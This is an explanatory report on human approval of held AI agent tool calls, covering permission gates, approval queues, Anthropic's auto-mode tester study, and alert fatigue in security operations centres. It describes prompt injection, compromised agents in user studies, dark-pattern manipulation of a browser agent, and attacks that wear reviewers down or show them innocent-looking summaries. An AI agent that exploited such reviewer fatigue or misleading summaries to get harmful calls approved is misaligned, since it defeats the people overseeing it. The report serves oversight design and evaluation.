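# Human review of held AI agent actions: approval queues, explanations of consequences, and alert fatigue

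## What a reviewer of agent actions is asked to decide

Human review of AI agent actions means pausing some of the operations an AI agent requests until a person approves or denies them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) uses "AI agent" to mean a system that combines a large language model with ordinary software that can run external tools when the model calls on them. The model itself produces only text. When that text contains a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format to do something such as send a file or delete a record, the software carries it out.

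A mistake in a conversation often affects only the text, but when an agent calls tools in live software, the same mistake can delete a file, leak a secret or make an unintended transfer (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Securing Computer-Use Agents*). Among the permission systems Michael and Roesner studied whose designers stated a threat, most guard against a benign but fallible agent. Such an agent goes wrong in two main ways. The model may hallucinate, producing something false and acting on it, or it may succumb to prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a web page, an email or a file and the model treats that text as an instruction.

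### The gate and its three verdicts

The gate is software between the model and the tools that decides, before a tool call runs, whether to allow, hold or refuse it. An allowed call runs immediately, a held call waits for a person's decision, and a refused call does not run and no person reviews it first.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has rules for all three verdicts (deny, ask and allow). It checks them in that order and applies the first match, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrower allow rule. Claude Code enforces the rules outside the model, so a prompt can change what the model attempts but not what the gate lets through. Docker's *Permissions* has the same three verdicts in a different order (deny, allow, ask). If a call matches both an ask rule and an allow rule but no deny rule, Claude Code asks a person, while Docker allows the call without asking.

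A gate can include an AI model as well as rules. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Holding an action for approval also assumes that someone is there to answer. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, when a developer runs Claude Code from a script without choosing a mode, the software denies every call that needs approval unless the developer has supplied a rule or a program to answer instead.

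A call's length and complexity are poor guides to its consequences. Chen and colleagues distinguish the action a model selects from the permission the system exercises as a result. One click can confirm a destructive operation, and one typed command can reach files, networks and running programs. A reviewer who approves a call approves both the operation and the use of whatever authority the agent's account has.

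### The life of a held call

A company might use agents to handle invoices, customer email and software maintenance. An employee asks one of them to send the quarter's sales figures to the company's auditors. The model writes a call to the email tool with a recipient, a message and an attached spreadsheet. The next steps follow the sequence in LangChain's *Human in the loop*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents.

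Before any tool runs, the software checks each tool call in the model's response against a policy. The policy can hold every call to a particular tool, such as all emails, or only calls with certain arguments, such as emails to outside addresses. The email to the auditors is going outside the company, so the software saves the agent's state, pauses the agent and requests a decision. The agent can stay paused until somebody answers.

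The reviewer has up to four options: approve, edit, reject or respond. Approving lets the call run exactly as the agent proposed it. Editing changes the arguments first; LangChain gives the example of changing an email's recipient. Rejecting cancels the call and sends the agent a reason. Responding is for tools that exist only to ask a person a question, and the reviewer's reply becomes the tool's output. After the reviewer decides, the software runs the call or reports the rejection to the model, and the agent continues.

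A denial does not end the task. The model reads the reason and may try another route. In Claude Code, denying a call with a comment sends the agent back to work with that comment, while denying one in the main conversation without a comment stops the agent's turn. *Let the Agent Do It* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that permission systems distinguish between rejecting a single action and rejecting a whole approach. If the reviewer stops the email to the auditors without giving a reason, the agent has to guess whether the address was wrong or the figures must not leave the company.

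Software faults can also undo a decision after the reviewer has made it. LangChain warns against using "respond" to deny a call, because the model receives the reply as a successful result. If a policy tests a call's arguments, the test runs again when the agent resumes. If the result differs, the tool runs and the software ignores the reviewer's answer, even a rejection. If a reviewer submits several answers at once and one is invalid, the other calls can run while the screen still shows them as pending, and a second click then runs them again.

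### The user in mid-task and the appointed reviewer

Two different people may receive the request. One is the user, who set the agent a task and now has to answer a prompt in the middle of it. A typical Claude Code prompt contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself, the line "This command requires approval" and a choice of answers. Besides answering yes or no, the user can sometimes allow all similar commands in future or switch to automatic review.

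The user knows what the task is and can judge whether the call belongs to it. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. They found that people understand an agent mainly through the outputs, changes, logs and reasoning traces they can see and review. People are less clear about how the agent uses data and what it does in the background. How closely they look depends on trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action. These findings are based on practitioners' own accounts, which may differ from what they actually do.

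The other person is an appointed reviewer, who decides on held calls from other people's agents. The calls wait in an approval queue, which has rules for their order, routing and expiry. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers, builds such a queue for expense claims. Each entry shows an amount, a description and the requester's name. The software records who approved each claim, sends a reminder after four hours, escalates to a manager after a day and stops waiting after seven days, though Cloudflare's mechanism can hold a task for months or longer. For sensitive operations, the software can require several approvers, none of whom may vote twice.

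An appointed reviewer can know the company's policies better than the user does and can notice when three agents make the same odd request in one morning. Reviewing is also part of the reviewer's job, whereas it interrupts the user's work. But the reviewer did not set the task, has not followed the conversation that led to the call and may never have opened the file in question. An entry with an amount, a description and a name provides little of that context. For the email to the auditors, the user can say at once whether auditors were part of the plan. The appointed reviewer may know, as the user may not, that the spreadsheet should not go to anyone before the results are public.

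### How deployed products seek approval

Michael and Roesner compared 21 proposed permission systems, published between 2024 and 2026, with five commercial agents, which they tried out in late May and early June 2026. The five were the Claude chatbot, the desktop agent Claude Cowork, ChatGPT in chat mode and in agent mode (which operates a remote browser), and OpenAI's Codex. They focused on permissions that individual users can set, rather than one policy for all users of a product.

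Only three of the 21 proposals rely on the user to judge calls as they arise, whereas four of the five commercial agents stop and ask at least some of the time. Twelve of the proposals try to spare users the work of specifying permissions: six accept them in plain language, five predict them from context such as the user's request, and one predicts them from a few earlier decisions. Among the commercial agents, ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every action that its permissions covered, and users could not approve actions in advance.

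Users had little control over what the commercial agents did without asking. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely. Codex had an automatic reviewer that users could switch on, but only for all tools in a session at once. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking even when its "Needs approval" setting was chosen, so a user can expect a review that does not happen. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July 2026. All five products are closed, so the comparison is based on their outward behaviour and, for Claude, on entries in the browser's log.

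The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes designs with more than one level of user involvement. OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, had three levels: users confirmed actions with real-world consequences, actively watched the agent on sensitive sites such as email, and could not delegate certain high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents has two. The user either confirms a proposed action or gets control back from the agent and can change the parameters or add context before anything runs.

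The products have changed since Michael and Roesner tried them. In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. One reason it gave was a large test in which people missed most dangerous commands. An October update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the same default for most Claude apps. Some calls still go to a person. An explicit ask rule forces a prompt, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic continues to recommend that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

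### Two errors, and how to count them

A reviewer who approves a harmful call may allow irreversible damage. Denying a legitimate call delays work, prompts the agent to look for a workaround, and gives people a reason to turn off the approval step.

Whether a call is harmful depends on more than its text. Anthropic notes that the same upload of code can be routine or a leak, depending on whether the destination is private or public. It also depends on what the user wants. Michael and Roesner imagine a rule that lets passport details go only to recognised airlines. This rule would frustrate a traveller who books through a specialist service, and it would be too loose for one who never wants to share those details.

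Suppose the example company's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day, of which 10 are harmful. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose also that on one day the gate refuses nothing and holds 208 calls, 8 of them harmful and 200 harmless, and that reviewers deny 6 of the 8 harmful calls. The usual measures are then as follows.

| Measure | Definition | On this day |
| --- | --- | --- |
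| Base rate | Share of all tool calls that are harmful | 10 of 10,000, or 0.1% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless calls that the gate holds or refuses | 200 of 9,990, or about 2% |
| Precision | Share of held or refused calls that are harmful | 8 of 208, or about 4% |
| Recall | Share of harmful calls that the gate holds or refuses | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| Catch rate | Share of harmful calls put before a reviewer that the reviewer denies | 6 of 8, or 75% |

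The first four quantities describe the traffic and the gate, and only the catch rate describes the reviewers. When the gate refuses nothing, the share of harmful calls that the system stops is recall multiplied by catch rate, here 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%. Four harmful calls ran, including two that better reviewing would not have stopped because they never reached a reviewer.

In a real company nobody has the list of the ten harmful calls, so these rates can only be estimated from the day's records. One way to measure the catch rate is a seeded test, in which the queue's operators insert a harmful case, altered so that running it does no damage, and see whether the reviewer denies it.

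Even though the gate in this example finds most of the harmful calls, a reviewer sees about 25 harmless calls for each harmful one. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and accuracy of people who receive many alarms, most of them false or unimportant. Approval fatigue is the same decline in people who must repeatedly approve actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users who stop paying close attention to what they approve.

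Two narrower terms recur in the literature. Habituation is a weakening response to something a person has seen many times, such as a prompt that always looks the same. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions without checking them, such as a "low risk" label beside a held call. The two can work together, and an attacker can exploit both. Bengio and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research on possible attacks that wear reviewers down with requests or show them innocent-looking summaries.

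### What would happen, and what would have changed the verdict

A reviewer who sees only the text of a call must work out its effects. Software can instead describe them in an outcome counterfactual, a statement of what would happen if a held call ran, or would have happened if a refused call had run. For the email to the auditors, it might read: "If this call runs, a spreadsheet with the names and addresses of 4,200 customers will go to a recipient outside the company." The software can generate that sentence only if it has information about the spreadsheet's contents. Some of that information comes from lineage, the record of which earlier data and files an item was made from. Here, the lineage might show that the agent built the sales summary from the customer database and left the customers' details on a second sheet.

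A rule counterfactual instead states what would have changed the gate's decision: "The gate would have allowed this email if the recipient's address had been inside the company." That explains the hold and may help whoever maintains the rules, but it doesn't indicate whether the email is safe to send. Claude Code's prompt for the test suite has neither kind of statement. "Run the test suite" names the action without its effects, and "This command requires approval" gives no reason for the hold.

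## How reliably people catch dangerous agent actions

Anthropic cited a test when it made automatic review the default. The test showed people a known dangerous command in the middle of their work and counted how many denied it.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. The study was in effect a seeded test with one case per person. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

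The testers denied the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers denied 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

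| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester denied | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The programmer Simon Willison pointed out on his weblog that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. People would have caught few of those, since testers denied only 5% of the commands that the classifier allowed, compared with 15% of the ones it blocked. If the same testers had reviewed whatever the classifier let through, the total stopped would have risen from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. This estimate assumes that people would behave the same way under that arrangement, but someone who sees only a few prompts a day might read them more closely.

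Anthropic does not state how many harmless prompts the testers denied, or how many the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. Without those numbers, the scores are hard to interpret, because a reviewer who denied everything would score 100%. The closest substitutes are that ordinary Claude Code users deny 3% of permission prompts, and that the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless tool calls in an earlier test on Anthropic employees' tool calls. The testers approved the dangerous command about six times out of seven. If their habits resembled those of ordinary users, they still denied it at more than four times their usual rate, which suggests they could tell it from harmless commands to some degree.

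### Approval rates in ordinary use

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. In August it put the figure at 97%. Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users click without reading.

The approval rate alone doesn't show how many harmful calls reviewers catch. At the example company, the gate holds 208 calls in a day, 8 of them harmful. Suppose the reviewers deny six calls and approve 202, an approval rate of 97%. If all six denied calls were harmful, the reviewers caught 75% of the harmful calls. If only one was harmful, they caught 12.5%, and the approval rate is still 97%. A perfect reviewer, who denied only the eight harmful calls, would approve 96%. When most held calls are harmless, careful and careless reviewers have nearly the same approval rate.

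For the same reason, the rise from 93% to 97% is weak evidence that users became less careful between March and August. Anthropic does not describe the periods or the numbers of prompts behind the two figures. Newer models may propose fewer objectionable commands, which would raise the approval rate even if users were just as careful. But users also write rules that let routine commands through without a prompt, so the remaining prompts should be riskier on average and, if people read them, approved less often.

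Claude Code can present a plan for a whole piece of work before it starts. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, against 3% of individual permission requests, and takes this as a sign that they scrutinise plans more closely. But a plan also contains far more to disagree with than a single command does. A user may reject one for reasons unrelated to danger, such as a roundabout route or a missing test. The gap therefore reflects differences in both how closely users look and what they are judging.

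Many users have turned off some or all of the permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have at some time used the bypass or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run unprompted, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. By Anthropic's count, 5% of the rules allow any shell command, and another 43% allow programs such as Python to run whatever code the agent gives them, which in practice is almost as broad.

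These figures record what users did with their settings, so they are better evidence of impatience with prompts than the approval rate is. Bypassing prompts also limits how many dangerous commands human review can stop. If dangerous commands were spread evenly over all sessions, and people caught 13.6% of those they saw, the bypassed sessions alone would reduce the share stopped to about 10%. The broad rules would lower it further. But bypassing is not always reckless, because some users do it inside an isolated environment where the agent can damage little of value.

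### Limits of the tester study

Anthropic built the classifier, sells the product that contains it, and published the result in the announcement that made it the default. An outside vendor recorded the answers, which makes the count of approvals more trustworthy, but it is still unclear how the organisers chose the commands, and the announcement does not list them. If they chose the kinds of danger that the classifier's designers had in mind, its 89% score is too high an estimate for unfamiliar dangers. The choice of commands could also have lowered the human score, since a command that looks clearly dangerous to a security engineer may mean nothing to a tester. Anthropic calls the participants "paid professional testers" in one place and "paid developers" in another. If many of them could not read shell commands fluently, the human score of 13.6% is too low an estimate for experienced programmers.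 Press coverage does not resolve these questions, since Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) repeats the company's figures and quotes its staff.

The test setting could have raised or lowered the result. Testers had no files of their own to lose, and some may have reasoned, correctly, that a destructive command in a test environment would hurt nobody. They also knew less than an owner would about which commands belonged in the project. Developers working on their own code should do better for both reasons. But the testers knew they were being watched, which usually makes people more careful. Developers with a deadline and months of identical prompts behind them might do worse.

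The swap probably made the dangerous command easier to catch than it would be in real use. The organisers replaced the prompt's text, so the command may not have followed from what the agent had been doing, and an attentive tester could have noticed the mismatch. A harmful call that grows out of the agent's own work would look more plausible. Dangerous commands are also likely to be rarer than one per session in ordinary use, so people would have even less reason to expect one. Both points suggest that 13.6% overstates the real catch rate.

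Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study gives a good estimate of the group's catch rate but almost no information about any individual's. The 13.6% could mean that one tester in seven would catch nearly every dangerous command and the rest would catch none, or that every tester had a one-in-seven chance each time. An employer could solve much of the problem by choosing the right reviewers in the first case, but not in the second. The testers also had no chance to learn from experience, and someone who finds out they approved a dangerous command may read later prompts differently.

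The count of wrong approvals also does not separate their causes. A tester may not have read the command, may have read it without understanding what it would do, or may have understood it and thought it acceptable in a test. Showing fewer prompts might help in the first case, and describing the consequences might help in the second. The study therefore does not show how much better people would do if the prompt described the consequences.

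scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, a much less formal source, reports the results of a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands. Over 40,000 plays, they caught about two thirds of the threats. The players chose to play a game about permissions and knew that it contained threats, so the rate is little evidence of how people do in ordinary work. The difference from 13.6% does fit the view that people can recognise many dangerous commands but miss them at work because they are attending to something else. Some of the game's prompts had no clear answer. For example, one command would read a configuration file in which some developers keep passwords for online services and others keep nothing sensitive, so players could not tell from the prompt whether to deny it.

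Anthropic's evidence from real work agrees with its experiment. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm as severe as deleting rows from a live database, which the user had not explicitly requested, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Using real sessions avoids the objection about artificial settings, but the comparison has other weaknesses. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The sample also contains only flagged sessions. If a session can be flagged just because the classifier blocked an attempt, the auto mode group would include many sessions in which nothing harmful ran, which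 would make its rate look low.

This evidence all comes from users who approve calls from their own agents during a task. An appointed reviewer works under different conditions and may see far more prompts in a day, so the 13.6% figure may not apply to an approval queue.

### How practitioners say they decide

Salerno and colleagues' 2026 interviews and survey show how practitioners believe they respond to permission prompts. Of the 115 survey respondents, 107 answered the questions on permissions, and they could choose more than one answer. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Many said they look at one part of the request, with 31.8% checking the file it names and 25.2% concentrating on the command or title.

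Their attention depends on what the agent asks for. About three quarters (76.6%) look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Almost all (98.1%) are more willing to grant access if it is read-only, and 82.2% if the agent runs in an isolated environment. Two thirds (67.3%) are less likely to approve a request that does not fit the task. More than half said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%) or full administrative control of the machine (56.1%), but only 23.4% said they would never let it delete files.

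These rules of thumb are sensible, but they rely on what a person can see at a glance, such as the type of operation, the file name and the general fit with the task. A harmful call that looks like a routine read or an ordinary script would not trigger any of them.

How carefully people review a request also depends on things unrelated to it. In the survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate because it is self-reported. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the agent kept asking for similar ones. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster. A third interviewee described almost abandoning review when a delivery was due in three hours.

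Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference. If a user approves twenty requests because they are tired, and a permission system that learns from past decisions treats this as a preference, it will stop asking about such requests even after the user has rested. A person's approval also doesn't show that an action was within the task. In an experiment by Yan that Salerno and colleagues describe, people had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the task.

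Preference and fatigue should produce different patterns in approval records. Users acting on preference decide based on the content of the request, so someone who is happy with edits to test files will still refuse to send customer data abroad. When users are fatigued, their decisions vary with how many prompts they have already answered, the time of day or how close a deadline is, whatever the request contains. The practitioners' accounts include both patterns, but readers of an approval log can't tell them apart without that context.

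The respondents were volunteers recruited through professional contacts, social media and online forums, so the sample may overrepresent people with strong views on permissions. They also had good reason to describe themselves as careful. The 47.7% who say they read carefully are not directly comparable with the 13.6% of testers who caught the dangerous command, because the two groups are different people in different settings, and somebody can read a command carefully without recognising what it will do. Still, teams should not rely on reviewers' own accounts of how carefully they read.

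### Supervising agents that meet deceptive content

Two experiments studied a harder situation, where someone has arranged the material the agent encounters to mislead the agent, the person, or both. Neither used an approval queue, but both measured how much people notice when an agent acts for them.

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recruited 303 people online, most of them frequent AI users, and gave each person three of nine tasks. The tasks included answering email, planning a trip, preparing a medical report and assessing a job candidate's code. In every task an attacker had compromised the agent, so its work no longer served the user. The participants did not know the experiment was about security. Afterwards the researchers asked them whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

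Each participant worked under one of three kinds of warning. Participants reported noticing something odd 8.6% of the time with a single notice at the start, 20.0% with a small reminder beside every answer, and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious and stayed until they acknowledged it. The share who could say what was wrong was lower, at 2.7% with the opening notice and 17.2% with the interrupting alert.

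The alert helped most where checking was easy. In the cover letter task, noticing rose from 6.3% with the opening notice to 40% with the alert, and in the web search task it rose from 9.8% to 50%. It rose only from 7.9% to 15% in the travel task and from 9.3% to 15% in the email task. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how much effort checking takes, since a letter's faults are visible on the page while an itinerary or an email exchange has to be checked in detail.

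Warnings also often had the unwelcome effect of raising trust in the agent among participants who missed the problem, some of whom explained that the alerts had made them feel protected. Participants who were confident they could spot problems with AI noticed no more than those who were not. Li and colleagues offer only thin evidence for their argument that technical experts are more vulnerable than other users because experts judge the quality of the output and take the process on trust. With the opening notice, experts noticed 6.8% of problems and others 9.6%, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups of 69 and 114.

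The paper's method section describes random assignment to three groups of about 100, but the results list groups of 183, 60 and 60. If the assignment was less even than described, the comparison between warnings is weaker, and groups of 60 are too small to rank the reminder against the alert in any case. The paper also counts 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack, so the lower percentages are probably shares of tasks, not people.

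The noticing rate also differs from a catch rate, which is the share of harmful calls that people would deny. Asking about anything unusual invites people to recall doubts they did not act on, which would make the noticing rate too high an estimate of the catch rate. It could also be too low, because nobody asked the participants to approve a specific action at the moment it mattered, and such a request might have made some of them look.

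In the other experiment, reported in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues compared people working alone with people supervising an agent. They built 16 websites, each with one manipulative design that steers visitors into buying, sharing or agreeing to more than they meant to. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing the other eight. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement.

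People avoided the manipulation more often when they supervised in ten of the 16 tasks, equally often in four, where everybody succeeded both ways, and less often in two. Tang and colleagues write that supervision did better in 14 tasks, which is more than their results show. The largest gain was from 33% to 80%, but each percentage comes from about a dozen people or fewer, so the results for single tasks are rough.

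It is unclear how much of that gain came from the supervisors. In an earlier phase of the research, Operator did the tasks without a supervisor. It avoided the manipulation in eleven and stopped to ask the user in the other five. With supervisors, avoidance rates were between 91% and 100% in those eleven tasks, but between 25% and 82% in the five where Operator had asked the user. Supervisors still did better than unaided people in four of those five, but the failures were concentrated in the situations where a design that relies on human approval needs the person to be right.

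Participants also reported noticing no manipulation more often when they supervised the agent (66% of cases) than when they worked alone (59%). When supervising, several looked only at the item the agent had selected. Thirteen of the 22 said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice, and that effort left less attention for the website. They often avoided harm by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, without recognising the manipulation itself. This approach fails when the harmful step looks like what the person expected. Watching a recording is easier than supervising a live agent because the viewer can pause, but it is also less involving because nothing real depends on the outcome.

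### The decline over a session

Anthropic reports that its testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's catch rate stayed flat. Some press accounts repeat these figures, but they come from Anthropic itself. They are the only measurement in this report of a catch rate falling as prompts accumulate.

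Anthropic does not say how the organisers decided when each tester would see the dangerous command, so it is unclear whether the prompts caused the fall. Each tester saw only one such command, so the comparison is between different people who saw it early or late. If the organisers chose the moment at random, and every tester stayed long enough to reach it, the two groups should have been alike at the start, and repetition is the natural explanation. If the late group consisted of people who happened to get through many prompts, it may have been made up largely of people who click quickly and would have approved the command at any point.

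The size of the late group also matters, and Anthropic does not report it. If the group had 100 people, an observed rate of 5% would be compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 11%, which is still clearly below 17%. If it had only 20 people, the range would extend above 17%, and the decline could be due to chance.

Other studies provide good evidence that people pay less attention to prompts they have seen many times, but the estimate that the catch rate for dangerous agent actions falls by about two thirds within a session is inferred from one company's study. Laboratory studies of security warnings have found that repeated exposure reduces attention. A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they had grown less careful as they used the tools, but this may have happened over months rather than in one sitting. Some of Li and colleagues' participants said they checked less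 after the agent had done well, but the experiment assessed each person at only one point in time and left the decline of vigilance to future work.

Anthropic divided its data at 50 prompts, but the results do not show that reviewers' attention holds up until then and fails afterwards. A team that wants to limit how many calls a reviewer handles in one sitting would have to find its own number by placing seeded tests at random points in its reviewers' sessions and comparing the catch rates at different points.

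## False alarms in security monitoring and their effect on analysts

Research on people who approve agent actions is only beginning, but security researchers have studied a similar job for more than two decades. A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for signs of attack. Detection tools compare activity with rules and raise an alert when something matches. A central system collects the alerts, and analysts decide which to investigate. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes three tiers of analysts: the first sorts incoming alerts, the second investigates incidents, and the third hunts for hidden threats and does forensic work. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that 79% of centres operate around the clock and that the most common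 team size is two to ten people.

A security analyst's job resembles an appointed reviewer's. Both get a stream of items that software has flagged, most of them harmless, and have to find the harmful ones without full knowledge of the work behind them. Analysts are the best-studied people who do this, and their failures can be expensive.

In 2013, attackers stole customers' card details from the American retailer Target. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, recount that a new $1.6 million detection tool recognised the malicious software and raised an alarm. Target's centre in Bangalore passed it to Minneapolis, where the staff ignored it. The tool could have deleted the file automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off, in effect replacing an automatic refusal with a request for human judgement. Alahmadi and colleagues say that centres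 commonly switch such functions off because, after seeing many false alarms, they do not trust software to act without disrupting the business.

### How rare events swamp an accurate detector

Most alerts are false even when the detector is good, and the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a gate with recall *r* and false-positive rate *f* checks *N* tool calls, and the base rate is *b*. The gate stops (holds or refuses) *N* × *b* × *r* harmful calls and *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f* harmless calls. Dividing the harmful calls stopped by all the calls stopped gives the precision, and *N* cancels out:

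precision = (*b* × *r*) ÷ (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

This is a form of Bayes' theorem, which Axelsson (2000) applied to security alerts in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. When harmful events are rare, *b* is tiny and 1 − *b* is almost 1. Recall then counts for little, because the formula multiplies it by *b*, while it multiplies the false-positive rate by 1 − *b*. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging a detector by its accuracy without considering how rare its target is.

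Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen users, whose computers write a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. A detector that caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000 would have a precision of 66%. If its recall fell to 70%, its precision would fall to 58%. If it instead wrongly flagged one harmless record in 1,000, its precision would be about 2% even with perfect recall.

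The example company's agents make 10,000 calls a day, of which 10 are harmful. A gate with 90% recall stops 9 of the 10. If its false-positive rate is 5%, it also stops about 500 of the 9,990 harmless calls. The table compares this gate with the one that held 208 calls in a day, and with a gate that has the 0.4% false-positive rate Anthropic reported for its classifier.

| Recall and false-positive rate | Harmful calls stopped | Harmless calls stopped | All calls stopped | Precision |
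| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% and 5% | 9 | about 500 | about 509 | 1.8% |
| 80% and 2% | 8 | about 200 | about 208 | 4% |
| 83% and 0.4% | about 8 | about 40 | about 48 | 17% |

Improving the recall of the 5% gate would hardly help its reviewers. Perfect recall would raise its precision only from 1.8% to 2.0%, while halving its false-positive rate would raise precision to 3.5%. A gate with 83% recall would need a false-positive rate of about 0.08%, or eight harmless calls stopped a day, for half of the calls it stops to be harmful.

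Precision also depends on how common harmful calls are, which the gate's designers do not control. If only one call in 10,000 were harmful, the precision of the 0.4% gate would drop from 17% to 2%. A company that makes its agents safer should therefore expect a larger proportion of the calls held for review to be harmless. For the same reason, a gate's precision in a test with many harmful calls does not predict its precision in daily use.

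The choice between the 5% gate and the 0.4% gate depends on how reviewers respond to false alarms. If both gates hold every call they stop, the 5% gate sends reviewers 9 harmful calls a day and the 0.4% gate sends 8.3 on average. With equally attentive reviewers, the 5% gate therefore prevents more harm. The 0.4% gate prevents more if its shorter queue raises reviewers' catch rate by about a twelfth, for example from 60% to just over 65%.

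Axelsson expected false alarms to have a much larger effect than that. He assumed that operators could tolerate at most 50% of alarms being false, and thought even this was generous because most operators would have lost faith in the system by then. But he took the limit from research on power stations, paper mills and ships, and noted that nobody had tested it on security analysts.

### What analysts mean by "99% false positives"

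Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners online and interviewed 21 people from seven centres, five of them in Britain. Fourteen of the survey respondents agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve agreed that the number of alerts is overwhelming.

The figure in the paper's title is one lead analyst's estimate for one centre. The analyst said in an interview that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives" and that the team still has to look at them. Survey respondents' estimates varied widely. One said that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

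An earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that staff did not see false positives as a significant problem, which seems to conflict with the 99% figure. Alahmadi and colleagues explain the conflict by distinguishing two things that analysts call by the same name. A false alarm in the strict sense has no security event behind it. A "benign trigger" is a correct alert about activity that has a legitimate reason. For example, a rule may correctly detect an outdated version of Java on a machine where the organisation has decided to keep it. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the 99% were mostly benign triggers, although the supporting statements they quote come from staff at other centres.

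Some alerts are hard to place in either group. One interviewee had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table", which is also a database command. Every sale raised an alert for SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a website's input. The centre could not switch the rule off, because a real attack might contain the same words.

Approval gates are likely to produce many benign triggers, because many of their rules describe ordinary work. The example company's gate held the email to the auditors because the address was outside the company. A more accurate detector would still hold that email, since the address really was outside. Somebody has to supply the fact that the address belongs to the company's auditors. Analysts need the same kind of knowledge. One team investigated heavy traffic from a customer to another company before learning that the customer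 had just bought that company. Another investigated strange network traffic that came from a security tool colleagues had installed without telling anyone.

A wrong alarm needs a better rule, while a benign trigger needs context or an exception. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) cites research finding that overly broad rules caused analysts a great deal of unnecessary work. It also repeats the criticism that software for sorting alerts after they are raised addresses the problem too late.

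### One centre's alerts, counted

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, measured what Alahmadi and colleagues had asked about. They worked with the security centre of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, where nine staff protect a research network with more than 17,000 users. One monitoring tool there raised 115.6 million alerts over 1,329 days between 2018 and 2022.

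The researchers sorted the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause. The tool raised about 25,000 alerts a day. Software dealt with 45% of them automatically, for example by blocking the address that caused the alert. That left nearly 14,000 a day, or about 1,500 for each member of staff.

| Cause of the alert | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
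| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

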